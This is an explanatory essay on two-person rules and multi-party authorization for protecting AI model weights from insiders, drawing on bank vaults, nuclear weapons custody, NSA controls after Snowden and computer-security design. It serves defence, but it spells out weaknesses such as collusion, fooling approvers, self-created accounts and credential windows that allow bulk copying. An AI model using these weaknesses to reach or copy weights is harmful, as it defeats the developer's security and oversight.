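# Two-person rules and multi-party authorization for access to AI model weights

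## What a two-person rule protects, and from whom

A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to take part before anyone can reach or change a critical asset. Banks apply such rules to vaults, casinos to cash counts and armed forces to nuclear weapons. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now apply them to model weights, the files that hold a trained model. In a computer system the rule is usually called multi-party authorization, and a request takes effect only after one or more other people approve it.

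Suppose an engineer at one of these companies needs to copy a model's weights to a new group of servers. Nobody at the company has standing access (permanent permission) to the storage system, so she, the requester, files a request that gives the system, the length of time and the business reason. A colleague, the approver, reads it and consents or refuses. If he consents, she gets access for the stated period only. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this arrangement "two-party control" and recommends it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier AI.

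### Weights and insiders

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on them because they bring together everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the refinements in method. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of this. He needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). He also needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

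Ordinary customers never receive the weights of such a model. They send questions to the developer's servers, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. OpenAI gave outsiders this kind of access to its most capable models so that the weights "remained controlled", according to a 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines escapes all of these controls. The developer cannot recall the copy or find out how many duplicates exist, so any control meant to prevent the loss has to work before the copy leaves. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

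A two-person rule suits model weights better than most of an AI company's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents and researchers' memories and can leak in conversation. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers and require a second person to approve access, which it cannot do for conversations. RAND adds that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and that most work with a model does not require free read access to the full set. A request for a complete copy should therefore be unusual enough to justify a second person's review.

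The approver guards mainly against insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. CISA's definition of an insider threat also covers unintended harm, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong address. For weights, the most important insiders are people with current, legitimate access, whether or not the organisation employs them.

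### The rule and its close relatives

Separation of duties is the broadest of several overlapping terms in this field. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. Its example is a payroll office, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. An organisation can enforce the principle through fixed roles that no one person may combine, as in the payroll office, or at the moment of access. NIST's example of the second method is the two-person rule, under which any authorised user may take the first step and any other authorised user may take the second. Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes a similar control in Google's office software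 for businesses, where certain sensitive changes that one administrator starts need another administrator's approval.

NIST's definition of *two-person control* requires at least two authorised people to keep material under continuous surveillance, each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures. Its *dual authorization* entry repeats the detection requirement. A colleague who approves a request he does not understand formally complies with the rule but defeats its purpose. The opening example lacks continuous surveillance, because the approver consents once, at the start, and the engineer then works alone until her access lapses. This kind of multi-party authorization controls who gets access, but other measures are needed to control what the engineer does with it.

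Split knowledge divides the secret itself. For example, two shop managers might each know half of the code to a safe, so that both must be present to open it. One definition in NIST's *split knowledge* entry requires only that no individual know the whole, and the managers satisfy it. A stricter definition in the same entry, for cryptographic keys, requires that a share reveal nothing about the key except possibly its length. The managers don't meet this requirement, because each half of the code makes the rest easier to guess. If the code has four digits, knowing two of them cuts the possibilities from 10,000 to 100.

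A k-of-n arrangement lets any k of n holders act together, so that one person's absence does not block everyone else. A sports club that lets any two of its three officers sign a cheque has a 2-of-3 arrangement. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key in this way and still meet the stricter definition. For k = 2, the method resembles drawing a straight line on a graph, where the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis and each holder receives one point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Larger values of k use curves that take more points to determine. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a working example from the internet's address system. ICANN,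 which runs that system, issues smartcards that each contain one share of a recovery key, and at least five holders must combine their shares to recover the key.

### Three questions for any design

Pedersen's review reduces two-person control to three questions, and they apply to weights as readily as to gold.

The threat to an asset depends on who wants it and what means they have. A petty thief brings burglary tools, while a state brings time, money and national resources, and either may have help from an insider. Pedersen criticises a US government definition of the two-person rule for neglecting this. The definition gives the example of two bank officials who sign a large cashier's cheque, but never specifies what the second signature protects.

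Pedersen distinguishes engineered from human implementations of the two-person rule. An engineered control is hardware or software that makes the rule difficult or nearly impossible to get round, such as a vault with two locks. A human control is a procedure that works only as long as people follow it. Many real arrangements combine the two. The vault's locks, for example, add little protection if staff ignore the instruction that one employee must never carry both keys. Similarly, a storage system can refuse to release weights without a second approval, but it cannot force the approver to read the request.

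Organisations usually rely on vetting to judge whether the people who operate the control are protecting their own access. They check employment history, criminal record, finances and sometimes mental health. Pedersen points out that this invites a regress, since somebody must also vet the vetters. The evidence for some of these checks is also thin. He cites a representative of the credit agency TransUnion who told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research linking credit reports to the likelihood of fraud. Vetting is meant to detect dishonesty, so it is little help when criminals threaten an honest employee's family.

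### Banking origins

Pedersen collected documents showing that the two-person rule long predates the Cold War, although he found security researchers who date it to that period, and many people associate it with two officers turning keys in a missile silo. In 1855, a British railway company was already shipping gold in safes with two different locks. The clearest early rules come from American banks, which rented out safe deposit boxes and were held responsible for what went missing.

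An 1878 decision of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court shows the gap that the rules later closed. At night, opening a customer's box required both the company's key to the vault and the customer's key to the box. During business hours the vault stood open, so the customer's key was enough. Someone burgled the box of a customer named Pollock, and the court found that the company had failed to take ordinary care.

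In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association presented recommendations for safe deposit companies. Pedersen considers its report the oldest foundational document he found on preventing unauthorised access in an industry. The committee complained that attendants often handled both keys, with the boxholder "at times not even within sight". It advised companies never to keep a key to a box after renting it out, to open and close the vault in the presence of two people, and to return a box to its place only while the renter watched. By 1914 a safe deposit company in Illinois had told the courts that its regular practice was to open each box only with two keys or two combinations, one belonging to the renter and the other to the company. The practice has lasted, and Towle (2012), writing as an officer of an insurer of Kansas banks, called systems without a second key inadequate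 and warned that they often cannot be insured.

The bankers wanted to protect themselves from liability. A company that could not open a box alone could credibly answer a customer who accused its staff of theft. The arrangement was sturdy because the two keyholders had opposed interests and each wanted protection from the other. A requester and an approver at an AI company share an employer and a workload and are often friends, so they have much less reason to suspect each other.

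### Four threats

A two-person rule is designed to stop one malicious person, or an attacker with one stolen account, from exposing the weights. It also catches one person's mistakes when the approver can recognise them. By itself, it does not protect against two people who cooperate to expose the weights.

If an engineer mistypes a destination and is about to send the weights to a server outside the protected network, a colleague who knows the network may catch the error, but not if they approve requests out of habit.

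A two-person rule mainly protects model weights from malicious insiders. Without the rule, an engineer with standing access can steal the weights and nobody will know. Under the rule, she must either deceive an honest colleague into approving a request, which leaves a record under her name, or find a route to the files that requires no approval.

An outsider can take over an employee's account by obtaining the password or hijacking a session. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of the RAND study, lists the compromise of existing credentials among nine categories of attack on weights. According to *Multi-party Approval*, documentation from the cloud data company Snowflake, requiring a second approval means an attacker would have to compromise several administrators' accounts instead of one. But an attacker with only one account can also send a plausible request from it,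 and the approver will see a familiar name.

Two insiders who act together, or collude, can satisfy a two-person rule because one can request access and the other can approve it. (CISA uses the word "collusive" differently, for one or more insiders who work with an outsider.) STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, which reproduces a US federal catalogue of security controls, claims only that separation of duties reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". The justification for relying on the rule anyway is a judgement, stated in Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, that malicious collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone.

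That judgement depends heavily on the design. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in a thousand is willing to steal weights, independently of the others. The chance that two particular employees are both willing is then one in a million. But NIST's description of the rule allows *any* other authorised user to take the second step. If a dishonest requester can choose among 200 possible approvers, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 18 per cent. The requester still has to find that person without alerting the rest. That is a real obstacle, but a much smaller one than odds of a million to one suggest, and persuasion or bribery would reduce it further. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, another reproduction of the federal catalogue, accordingly advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties.

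This reasoning predates AI systems capable enough to help an employee get around the rule, and general guidance has only begun to address them. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive but does not assess its wider role in insider incidents. For model weights, one question is whether AI helps one person avoid the rule, either by finding a path that no approver guards or by writing a request that an honest approver will accept. Another is whether it helps two people exploit the rule once one of them has agreed to approve whatever the other requests.

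## The two-person rule in nuclear weapons custody

Banks used the two-person rule to prevent theft. The US armed forces used it to stop one disturbed officer from setting off a nuclear weapon, and they specified in detail who may serve as the second person, what that person must know and what happens when the rule fails. Before that, the US government had spent years arguing over which institution should hold the bombs.

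### From divided custody to coded locks

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces could hold them only if the president directed it. In 1948 President Truman refused to hand them over to the military, saying they were not "military" weapons because they were "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" (Burr, 2025).

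The design of the early bombs helped keep custody divided, because crews could store the fissile core apart from the rest of the weapon. In 1950 Truman gave the military 90 assemblies without cores for training, and later that year he agreed to send others to England, Guam and several aircraft carriers while the cores stayed in the United States. As long as the Commission held the cores and the military held the aircraft, neither could use a bomb without the other.

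This arrangement ended through a long series of small decisions, which Wellerstein (2012) traces in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*. Truman sent a few complete weapons to Guam in 1951. In 1953 President Eisenhower gave the Defense Department the cores for the assemblies it already held, and by 1959 he had given it full control of every weapon stationed overseas. The stockpile grew from about 1,000 bombs when he took office, all but a few dozen held by the Commission, to about 18,000 when he left in 1961, with 90 per cent under military control. Wellerstein attributes the change to growing fear of a sudden war, a Commission that fought less hard for its role, and newer designs with the core sealed inside. He adds that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

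Many of the overseas weapons were on NATO allies' airfields. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, quotes an account of American visitors to Germany and Turkey who found aircraft ready for take-off with nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, one sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, told him to shoot the bomb. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy halted further shipments to the allies until plans for locks on the weapons were under way.

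On 6 June 1962 Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had listed four possible aims for such a lock in an attached memorandum of 29 May, each technically harder than the one before:

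1. to stop an "individual psychotic" from using a weapon;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. to prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat;
4. to make weapons useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized them by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly protected against a lone individual, and he expected the lock to add "probably decisive protection." He also expected it to deter troops who held the weapons from using them without orders. He did not think it could fully protect a seized weapon. That would require a mechanism to destroy the weapon when someone tried to bypass the lock, and this mechanism needed further development.

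A second custodian cannot stop a whole unit that wants to fire, so the weapon needs a lock whose code the unit does not have. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, including the American custodian in the field. If the custodian held it, readiness and control would be the same as they were without the lock. The lock's value against a group therefore depended almost entirely on how far from the unit the code was kept.

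Four months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine crew came close to using a nuclear weapon without orders. US ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the submarine, B-59, to the surface. Its captain believed war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, firing it required the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The rule stopped a mistake rather than a malicious act, because a colleague with the power to refuse judged the situation differently. In March 1963, the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the locks for NATO weapons the government's highest priority.

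### Dividing a code

These locks became known as permissive action links, or PALs. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) defines a PAL as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone inserts a prescribed code. Wiesner described simple hardware. Most bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that required a preset number. On bombs that could not take this lock, technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work.

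A coded lock can enforce the two-person rule through split knowledge. One person sets the first half of the code while the other looks away, and then they swap places. This has the same weakness as the shop managers' safe, since each person has only half the digits left to guess. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that fixing this by length alone requires doubling the code, because each half must be as long as the original code for the lock to be as strong against a dishonest keyholder as the original was against a stranger. Cryptographic secret sharing later offered a more flexible solution.

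Maintenance created another problem because a technician who replaced a power supply might see the code, so it was unsafe to give every weapon the same one. One solution was to use group codes, each shared by only a small batch of weapons, which limited what one technician could learn.

The U.S. Air Force now also divides knowledge between teams. Under split knowledge, no "individual or two-person concept team" has the complete information. A related procedure, split handling, keeps the components of a launch function apart so that no single team has access to all of them. For land-based missiles, its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) prohibits any individual, code courier team or installation team from having a combination of codes and devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. Under these rules, two colleagues who colluded would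 still lack something they needed.

### The two-person concept

The Air Force calls its two-person rule the two-person concept. The current text, last amended in 2022, requires much more of the second person than being present. A commander must authorise each team member. A supervisor must verify that the member holds a current reliability certification, has completed training in nuclear surety (the safety, security and control of the weapons), has the task as an assigned duty, knows the task's surety requirements, and can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure.

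The U.S. Air Force supports these requirements with training before anyone starts nuclear duties and again every 15 months. Each course ends in a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80 per cent. People who fail get further training and must pass a different test before they may work. A written test cannot show that someone would notice a colleague's wrong action, but noticing is easier because crews must carry out nuclear surety procedures exactly as written. The second person can compare each action with the checklist and object to any departure without guessing at the other's motives.

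A no-lone zone is an area in which at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Units mark the zone at entrances inside a facility but not on the outside, because signs there would show an intruder where to go. The partners should be able to observe each other, but the Air Force does not require them to keep each other constantly in sight. A team member may go briefly out of view if constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible, and when three or more people are present, one of them may use a lavatory that gives no access to the weapon. The deciding factor is whether someone has the opportunity to tamper, which the Air Force defines as the necessary time and physical proximity.

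Several further conditions prevent teams that would comply only on paper:

- A guard who controls entry to the zone cannot count as the partner of someone inside it.
- Two people who hold only interim reliability certification cannot form a team.
- An unqualified worker, such as a specialist called in for a repair, needs two qualified escorts, and they must be able to recognise a wrong act.
- People with access to Sigma 14 information, an Energy Department category that covers how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority, cannot join a team that could reach one.

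The last condition separates people who know how to defeat the safeguards from people who can touch the weapon. The missile rules contain a similar condition. Both launch officers must normally stay awake while a visitor is in their control centre. They may relax this rule for certain senior commanders, but only those who have never had access to the Air Force's studies of unauthorised launch.

It is a violation for a lone person in a no-lone zone to have the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if there is no evidence of tampering. Everyone must report such violations. After a loss of two-person control, technicians must verify again that a critical component works as certified before it goes back into service. If someone has stored or maintained a component improperly and the investigation cannot positively rule out tampering, the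 component loses its certification. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an earlier edition of the rule, made it a violation of military law for military personnel to ignore its mandatory provisions.

In 2013 the stated purpose of the two-person concept was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect act. The chapter on tamper control now gives the purpose as minimising and detecting opportunities for such an act, which is a more modest and probably more realistic aim.

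Personnel may depart from the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of a weapon, but they must report it afterwards. A war exercise does not qualify. Even in a real emergency, the missile rules forbid anyone to fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. An organisation writing rules for emergency access can likewise distinguish controls that people may temporarily set aside from those that always apply.

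### Launch crews and cryptographic keys

The Minuteman III is a land-based missile kept in an underground silo, and the crews who can launch it work in separate launch control centres. The U.S. Air Force requires two certified officers, including the crew commander, to be on duty in each centre. At every change of crew, a two-person team inspects the numbered seals on the launch panel and other critical equipment. One officer may then sleep. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act whenever the container with the authentication codes is unlocked, a code may have leaked, a seal is in doubt or the blast door is not secured.

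When a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it before either begins to enable the missiles. They leave the enable and launch switches in their normal position until an authenticated order directs otherwise. To launch, each officer inserts and turns a key. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the older Titan II missile, whose two launch switches were designed to be too far apart for one person to work both.

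Two officers who agreed to launch without orders would also need help from a crew in another control centre, or for every other crew to fail to stop them. In normal operation, at least two centres must monitor each silo and be able to block a launch from it. A launch command from a single centre starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other crews time to notice and cancel it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start blocking it at once. If one centre could launch a missile without another being able to monitor and block it, crews must manually lock the silo's safety switch or fit safing pins to the missile.

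The president alone has the authority to use a nuclear weapon, and the crew's officers check only whether the order is genuine. The president proves his identity with a card of codes that he alone carries. Burr reports that President Carter once left his card in clothes sent for dry cleaning and that President Clinton lost his.

The US government applies a related rule, two-person integrity, to its most sensitive cryptographic keys to prevent any one person from having access to them alone. Two people must be present when a key is out, and a safe with two locks protects it when they leave. The second person at a missile watches for an improper act against a physical device, whereas the main danger with a key is that someone reads or copies it, which takes seconds and leaves the original in place. The remedy also differs because the owner of a leaked key can replace it, after which the stolen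 copy cannot decrypt anything encrypted with the new key.

Launch codes fall between the two cases. A two-person team must control any device that holds them in readable form until someone overwrites, replaces or destroys the data. Elsewhere the Air Force accepts tamper-evident seals in place of a team, but not for a device that has handled an operational code that nobody can overwrite. This is probably because a seal reveals tampering only after it has happened, which is too late to protect a code that must stay in service.

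### Who may be the second person

The two-person rule assumes that a second person will usually be honest, alert and willing to object. The US armed forces try to make this assumption reasonable through the Personnel Reliability Program, now called the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. Everyone with physical access to a nuclear weapon must qualify under the program and is evaluated for as long as they do the work. Base medical and personnel offices have duties under the program because an illness, a course of medication or a family crisis can make a reliable person temporarily unfit.

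Screening reduces the risk from a pair by a larger factor than the risk from an individual. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred would misuse a weapon. A random pair would then consist of two such people once in 10,000 cases. If screening removes half of the people who would misuse a weapon, the figure falls to roughly one in 40,000, so halving the individual risk divides the risk for the pair by four. This calculation assumes that the two people are independent of each other, which is not true of crew members who share a base, a commander and a grievance.

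Pedersen gives the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004 as an example of coercion that screening cannot prevent. Two officials held keys to the vault, and the bank's procedure required both to take part in opening it. Gangs took control of both men's homes, held one man's family and kidnapped the other's wife. The two officials let the robbers in after closing time, and the robbers left with £26.5 million.

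### Minot-Barksdale and Malmstrom

In late August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The aircraft was supposed to carry cruise missiles without live warheads. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that should have caught the error. Handlers in the storage area were supposed to inspect the missiles against a schedule, but the schedule was out of date. The ground crew moved the missiles before that inspection was finished, and they did not look through the small windows that show whether a warhead is real. The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them. The navigator did not inspect the wing that carried the live warheads. The aircraft then stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours, and 36 hours passed before anyone discovered the mistake.

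The five checks were not independent. If they had been, and each missed an error one time in ten, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 cases. But the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and people at each stage relied on colleagues at the others. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent checks, so adding a sixth inspector with the same habits would have helped very little. In its own investigation, published that October, the Air Force blamed declining adherence to weapons-handling standards at both bases.

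The flight also showed that a two-person team protects a weapon only if its members know the weapon is there. The crews at Barksdale thought the missiles were harmless, so they had no reason to set up a no-lone zone around them. The current missile rules require a positive means of telling nuclear warheads from test and training versions.

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It initially suspended 34 officers, some for cheating and others for knowing about it but not reporting it. Investigators traced much of the problem to commanders who treated perfect scores as a condition for promotion, although 90 per cent was enough to pass. In March the Air Force removed nine officers from leadership posts at the base. Officials maintained that the cheating had not put the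 weapons at risk.

There is no evidence that any of these officers wanted to misuse a missile. But the two-person rule depends on people who will report a colleague, and at Malmstrom loyalty among junior officers had become stronger than the duty to report. The cheating also weakened the Air Force's evidence that each officer knew the procedures well enough to notice a partner's mistake. Unlike the people at Minot, who had stopped following the written procedure, the Malmstrom officers may have followed it on duty, but a checklist cannot correct their habit of covering for one another.

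### Warheads and weights

A stolen warhead leaves a gap in the inventory, and even with the careless inventory of 2007, the loss was discovered within two days. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original intact, so counting the files would not reveal the theft. The developer can learn of it only from access records or from the movement of data during the copying.

Weights are closer to launch codes in this respect, but a leaked code is tolerable because the Air Force can issue new codes and make the old ones worthless. Stolen weights keep working just as well after the developer trains a new model.

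Warheads also spend almost all their time in storage or on alert, and people come near them only for planned tasks, so it is practical to require two people at every contact. Weights, by contrast, are in constant use. Software loads them onto large numbers of servers to answer customers' questions, usually with no person involved, and no team could stand beside each machine. A two-person rule for weights can cover requests from people, but every automated route to the same files needs some other protection.

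The second person's task is also harder with model weights. A missile technician follows a fixed procedure, and any departure from it is suspicious. An engineer may have dozens of legitimate reasons to request access to weights, many of them new, and an approver has to judge whether the stated reason is true. Delay is also a bigger problem for a developer. A 30-minute timer is acceptable in a launch centre because crews almost never need to launch a missile, but engineers who wait for approval every day will press for exceptions. The civilian commission lost custody of the bombs through exceptions of this kind, each of which was reasonable at the time.

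Several features of nuclear custody could still apply to model weights. A developer can require approvers to show that they understand the systems they approve access to, and it can divide control between teams so that no single pair has everything it needs. It can also give a separate group the time and means to stop a transfer. The Air Force's ban on people who have studied how to defeat the safeguards will be much harder to copy. The ban works only while that knowledge is confined to a few known specialists, and an engineer with a capable AI system could work out the same weaknesses without appearing on a list.

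## How multi-party authorization works in computer systems

Software can apply a two-person rule to every request for a file without anyone standing beside the machine. This works only if the software controls every route to the file and no single person controls the software. Most of the design work in multi-party authorization goes into meeting these two conditions.

### Two keys and separate roles

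Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One is separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. An organisation can give the keys to different people, departments or programs, so that no single accident, deception or disloyal employee is enough to expose the information. Requiring a business reason in a request for model weights is an example of what their glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access. A prescript discourages abuse by creating an opportunity for human judgement.

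In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) pointed out that military computer security concentrated on preventing disclosure, while businesses worry more about integrity, meaning that nobody should be able to falsify the accounts. In their model, employees can change important data only by running certified programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Someone who certifies a program may not also run it. The model also divides a transaction among several people, so that one employee orders goods, another records the delivery and a third pays the invoice. A payment for goods that never arrived then leaves a mismatch in the books.

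Copying a file leaves no such mismatch, so the bookkeeping half of this model does little to protect weights. The half that requires certified programs is more useful, because if engineers can reach the weights only through those programs, the developer has far fewer routes to guard. The developer must then also control who can change the programs.

### The NSA's rule for system administrators

System administrators are the hardest insiders to restrict because they maintain the controls. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in *Two-Person Control Administration* (2009), note that dividing roles fails against an administrator who can replace the software that enforces the division. They cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union. He administered some of the bureau's counterintelligence computers and used them to check whether he was under investigation.

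Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), was also an administrator. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an NSA contractor in Hawaii removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. *The NSA and Snowden*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that his job included moving large amounts of classified data between computers, and that he copied files to a USB stick as he went. It adds that he used his privileges to create or alter accounts with higher clearance than his own and tricked at least one colleague into revealing a password.

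In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a congressional committee that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had the same kind of access, according to The Washington Times (2013). He then introduced a two-person rule. Under the rule, according to a news report quoted by Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and two people had to be present to enter a server room. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, said the rule would apply wherever administrators had elevated access, according to Fox News.

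The NSA had trouble carrying out the rule. It was one of 40 security measures that the director wanted finished by June 2015, and that month the agency reported 34 of them complete. The inspector general then audited seven measures that affected privileged users. A declassified copy of the audit report from the National Security Archive shows that the agency had only partly implemented two-person control of its data centres and machine rooms. At three of the four sites they visited, auditors saw unlocked server racks, so anyone who had entered the room could reach the equipment. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA's own inspector general still found the room controls inadequate two years later. A report covered by Defense One (2019) described the same gap, as well as removable media that staff had not properly scanned for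 viruses.

Closing that gap might not have stopped Snowden. *The NSA and Snowden* finds no indication that he exploited weak physical security, since he used accounts and transfers that his job allowed. As of 2016, the NSA had also not finished deploying the measures most relevant to his method, which were technology to monitor privileged users and a stronger login procedure for all of its highest-risk administrators. A developer that guards the server room but lets one person change accounts and transfer data in bulk would make the same mistake.

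Estimates of the cost differ, mainly because they use different baselines. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, warns that two-person control can double personnel costs. *The NSA and Snowden* counts about 80,000 NSA employees and contractors, including 1,000 administrators, and concludes that a second person for each administrator would add about 1 per cent to the payroll. Alexander also planned to cut the number of administrators by 90 per cent, but the 2016 audit found that the agency had not reduced its number of privileged users. The rule costs little when it applies to few people. Few people at an AI company need to handle whole copies of the weights, so requiring a second person for each request to do so should cost little.

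### One request from start to finish

The engineer's request to copy a model's weights to a new group of servers passes through six steps, and a determined insider could exploit a weakness at any of them.

The system first checks the requester's identity. Someone else could use her stolen password, so the system should also require something she physically holds, such as a security key. It must then establish that the requester and the approver are different people, which is difficult because software can only distinguish between accounts. Someone with both an ordinary account and an administrator's account might approve their own request. Someone who can create accounts or reset passwords can also pose as the approver, as Snowden's use of other people's accounts suggests. Changes to accounts therefore need a second person's approval too. *The NSA and Snowden* proposes that one group manage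 passwords and another manage fingerprint records, with neither group handling the documents.

She then states which files she needs, what she will do with them, where they will go, how long she needs access and why. The system should reject vague requests, such as one for "storage access". It can check some details automatically, including whether the destination belongs to the company and whether a manager has assigned her the task, but it cannot check whether she intends to do something else once she has access.

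The system must tie the colleague's approval to the exact request he read. Any edit must cancel the approval, or the requester could change the destination after he agreed. The system must also refuse approvals from the requester and from anyone who is not on the list of approvers. If nobody answers, the request should fail. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle fail-safe defaults. They recommend it because a mistake in a system that normally refuses access soon draws complaints, whereas a mistake in one that normally allows access may go unnoticed. These checks have to run on the servers that guard the weights, since the requester could tamper with software on her own laptop.

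After approval, the system issues a temporary credential that covers only the stated files, action and period. The storage system must check the credential on every read, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. If the approved action is a copy, it is safer for the system to copy the files from one named location to another without giving them to the requester. A time limit alone offers little protection against theft. Copying a terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so a one-hour credential would allow four full copies.

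The system must log every event, including refusals, and store the log where neither the requester nor the approver can alter it. If the log is unavailable, the system should refuse access; otherwise a thief could disable the log first. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that such records could replace prevention in computer systems, since a clever attacker can erase them. Even a perfect log only helps to identify the thief after the weights have been stolen.

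When the credential expires, the storage system must reject it and close any connection the engineer opened with it. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that letting someone finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may cause severe disruption. When someone is copying weights, interrupting the transfer is usually better, because the engineer can request access again and repeat it. Expiry does not affect existing copies, so the system should track where the files went and delete temporary ones.

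### Approval and duplication

In this sequence, the second person consents before the first person acts. Anthropic's two-party control works this way. *The NSA and Snowden* describes a stricter version from US government computer standards of the 1980s, in which one administrator can only queue changes and a second can only approve them, so nobody can both request and approve a change. Approval is quick and fits almost any task, but it depends on how carefully the approver reads the description of the proposed action.

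Duplication requires more work from the second person, who performs the whole task independently. ISE-T, a system built by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, gives each of two administrators an isolated copy of a machine's file system. Each makes the required change in their own copy, and ISE-T then compares the resulting files. If the changes match, it applies them to the real machine. Otherwise, it shows both administrators the differences so that they can correct them and try again.

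The researchers tested the comparison with nine experienced computer users, each of whom carried out 11 tasks. Ten were ordinary jobs such as installing a program, changing the machine's name or rescheduling an automatic task. The results table lists eight of the ten as equivalent. The exceptions were instructive:

- Installing a remote login service always produced different files, because each installation generates a random key.
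- When users enabled a small network service, some turned it on for two network protocols and others for one. Some also added a comment to the file, which made no practical difference but still broke the match.

The table somewhat overstates how closely users' results matched. It lists the results of two tasks as equivalent across users, but according to the accompanying text, users removed one package in two different ways, and one user scheduled a daily task differently from the rest. ISE-T detected these differences too, so two honest administrators would sometimes have to stop and reconcile their work.

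For the eleventh task, the researchers asked each user to create a back door, a hidden program that would later give the user full control of the machine. The users chose where and how to do it. Each built a different one, so ISE-T flagged every back door as a mismatch.

This is good evidence that ISE-T protects against one malicious administrator, because an honest colleague would not create a back door at all. It does not show that ISE-T protects against collusion. Two administrators who agreed on the same program, location and permissions would produce matching copies, and ISE-T would install their back door. A dishonest administrator might also exploit the reconciliation step by telling an honest colleague that the colleague had forgotten a file.

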